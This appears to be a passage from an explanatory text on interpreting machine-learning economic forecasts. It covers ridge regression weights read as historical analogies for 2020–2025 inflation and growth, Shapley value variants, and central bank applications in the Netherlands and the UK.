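In the third quarter of 2020, inflation was 4.5%, but the ridge model predicted deflation. Its weights on past observations show two reasons. The period resembled the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when inflation fell. It also looked like the opposite of the late 1970s, so those years of high inflation received negative weights, which lowered the forecast further. This second error follows from linearity, because opposite conditions produce opposite predictions in a linear model. It cannot occur in a random forest, whose weights are never negative.

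Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst who saw these contributions in advance could have removed the implausible ones and brought the forecast out of deflation. Checking the contributions is reasonable as a warning system, but removing them is untested as a method of correction, because the analyst would have to remove such contributions in every quarter, including those in which they helped.

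In the ridge model, the first quarter of 2021 closely resembled the 2010s, and the model forecast inflation close to 2% when the outcome was 4%. Kernel ridge gave large weights to 1974–1986 and forecast too much inflation. By the inflation peak in the second quarter of 2022, the other machine-learning models had shifted weight to the 1970s, but ridge had not. Its errors over 2020–2024 were 60% larger than those of an autoregression, according to the 2026 slides, so in this case the weights mostly explain a bad forecast. Ridge did much better at forecasting GDP growth a year ahead. Its errors from 2021 onwards were 48% smaller than the autoregression's and the smallest of the models compared.

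The other applications show how differently models read the same history:

- In forecasts for the first quarter of 2009, when unemployment was rising fastest, boosted trees placed 66% of their weight on 5% of the quarters and relied mainly on early 1975.
- In late 2022, neural networks and random forests forecast a contraction for early 2023 because they gave so much weight to the financial crisis and to earlier periods of rapid interest-rate rises. The contraction did not come. Ridge drew on the slow growth after 2009 and forecast growth near zero.
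- For early 2025, ridge forecast growth near its historical average. In a summary for policymakers, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel explain in *Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies* that its weights were low throughout the sample and partly offset each other.

A forecast can also be near the average because the models give high weights to past quarters in which growth was close to average. This happened for the recovery of late 2009, when the heavily weighted quarters were earlier recoveries. A reader therefore needs both the weights and the contributions, which are the weights multiplied by outcomes.

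Interpreting a ridge forecast through historical analogies needs some caution. A short position of −5.27 means that the positive weights sum to 6.27 and the negative weights to −5.27, so they largely cancel, leaving a total of one. The top 5% of quarters hold only 16% of the absolute weight, so a handful of episodes doesn't account for the forecast. Turnover of 98 over 17 quarters means that the weights change by a total of about six each quarter. Summing the weights over whole episodes, such as 1973–1975, gives steadier figures for the same reason that group totals do.

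Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list confidence bands for the weights as future work. With a fixed λ, ridge weights depend only on the predictors, so they have no sampling error from the outcomes. The uncertainty comes from λ and the choice of series, and a forecaster can examine it by changing both. Like the other decompositions, the weights explain the model's forecast. They show that ridge used 2008 to predict 2020, but they don't show whether the two periods had anything in common.

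### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a forecast, reveal the predictors one at a time, record how much the forecast changes at each step, and average each predictor's change over all possible orders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that for a linear model with independent predictors the result is simply

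$$\phi_k=b_k\,(x_{*k}-\mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the predictor's average. With standardised series this is $b_kx_{*k}$, the same term as in the first formula of this section.

When predictors are correlated, the answer depends on what the forecaster assumes about the predictors not yet revealed. The interventional version ignores the correlation and leaves them at their usual distribution, which gives the formula above again. The observational version updates them. If one survey is high, the other is probably high too, so revealing the first already changes the forecast through both coefficients. For two standardised predictors with correlation $r$, averaging over the two orders gives

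$$\phi_1=b_1x_{*1}+\frac r2\,(b_2x_{*1}-b_1x_{*2}),$$

and $\phi_2$ is the rest of the forecast. The next table applies both versions to the two unlucky samples, with both surveys at +1.

| | Interventional: first, second survey | Observational: first, second survey |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, least squares | 1.20, −0.70 | 0.30, 0.20 |
| First sample, λ = 5 | 0.55, −0.08 | 0.25, 0.22 |
| First sample, λ = 50 | 0.21, 0.12 | 0.17, 0.16 |
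| Second sample, λ = 5 | 0.09, 0.39 | 0.23, 0.25 |

The observational values hardly change between samples, and λ affects mainly their total, because the formula splits the credit almost evenly whatever the coefficients are. Even if the forecaster used the true effects of 0.5 and 0 as coefficients, the formula would still assign the second survey a credit of 0.24.

Chen and colleagues found the same thing when they predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size in health data on 25,535 people. Observational values gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model. They argue that each version suits a different purpose. For people refused a loan, interventional values better showed which changes would lower the model's predicted risk of default. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes out of 1,000, observational values found more of the relevant genes when the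 model was a lasso. Adding a ridge penalty to the lasso made the model itself spread credit across correlated genes, and interventional values then reflected the correlations better.

Specialists disagree about which version should be the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts researchers who recommend the interventional version for almost all uses with others who reject it for risk management because it evaluates the model at combinations of values that never occur. A high reading on one survey with an average reading on the other is such a combination, and a ridge forecast for it depends heavily on the penalty. For a ridge forecast of the economy, the observational version seems more useful for explaining what could be learned about growth from each indicator, and the interventional version for checking the equation.

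Neither version identifies causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces conditioning with an explicit causal diagram. The causal values equal the interventional ones if a third factor drives both predictors, and the observational ones if the two predictors influence each other. The forecast and the correlations are the same in both cases, so a forecaster cannot tell from the predictor data which answer is right.

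Exact observational values also require a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added predictor and reaches about $10^{39}$ with 130 series. Treating each group of series as one player makes the calculation manageable and divides the credit between groups instead of between near-duplicates.

### Central banks: from indicators to economic drivers

*Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025), a study from the Dutch central bank, compares forecasting methods over 2010–2023. Ridge was the most accurate machine-learning method overall, though these methods did not consistently beat the bank's official forecasts. The 129 series fall into eleven groups, such as the labour market, commodity prices and price expectations, and this grouping is all the information needed to calculate group contributions. In the preferred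 version, separate equations forecast each month's price change and the bank's economists add up the results. A group's contributions can be added up across months in the same way.

The Bank of England has published work on both main approaches to explaining forecasts by predictor. In *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph use Shapley values to explain forecasts of US unemployment a year ahead, and test statistically whether the contributions help predict the outcome. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* describes models that group the predictors within the equation, with separate blocks for real variables, nominal variables, financial indicators and expectations.

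Blocks alone do not separate demand from supply, which may jointly determine the link between activity and inflation (Bank Underground, *Boosted inflation*, 2025). In *Blockwise Boosted Inflation*, a decision-tree model of UK inflation, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger therefore set the direction of each effect in advance. With these restrictions, they attribute the recent inflation surge mainly to global supply shocks.

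A forecaster can also impose signs on ridge coefficients. In the first unlucky sample, with a penalty of 5, ruling out negative coefficients changes the ridge estimates to (0.49, 0), very close to the true effects. The forecast with both surveys at +1 rises only from 0.48 to 0.49. The restriction improves the explanation here because neither true effect is negative. If the second survey had a negative effect, the forecast would look just as good, but the explanation would be wrong.
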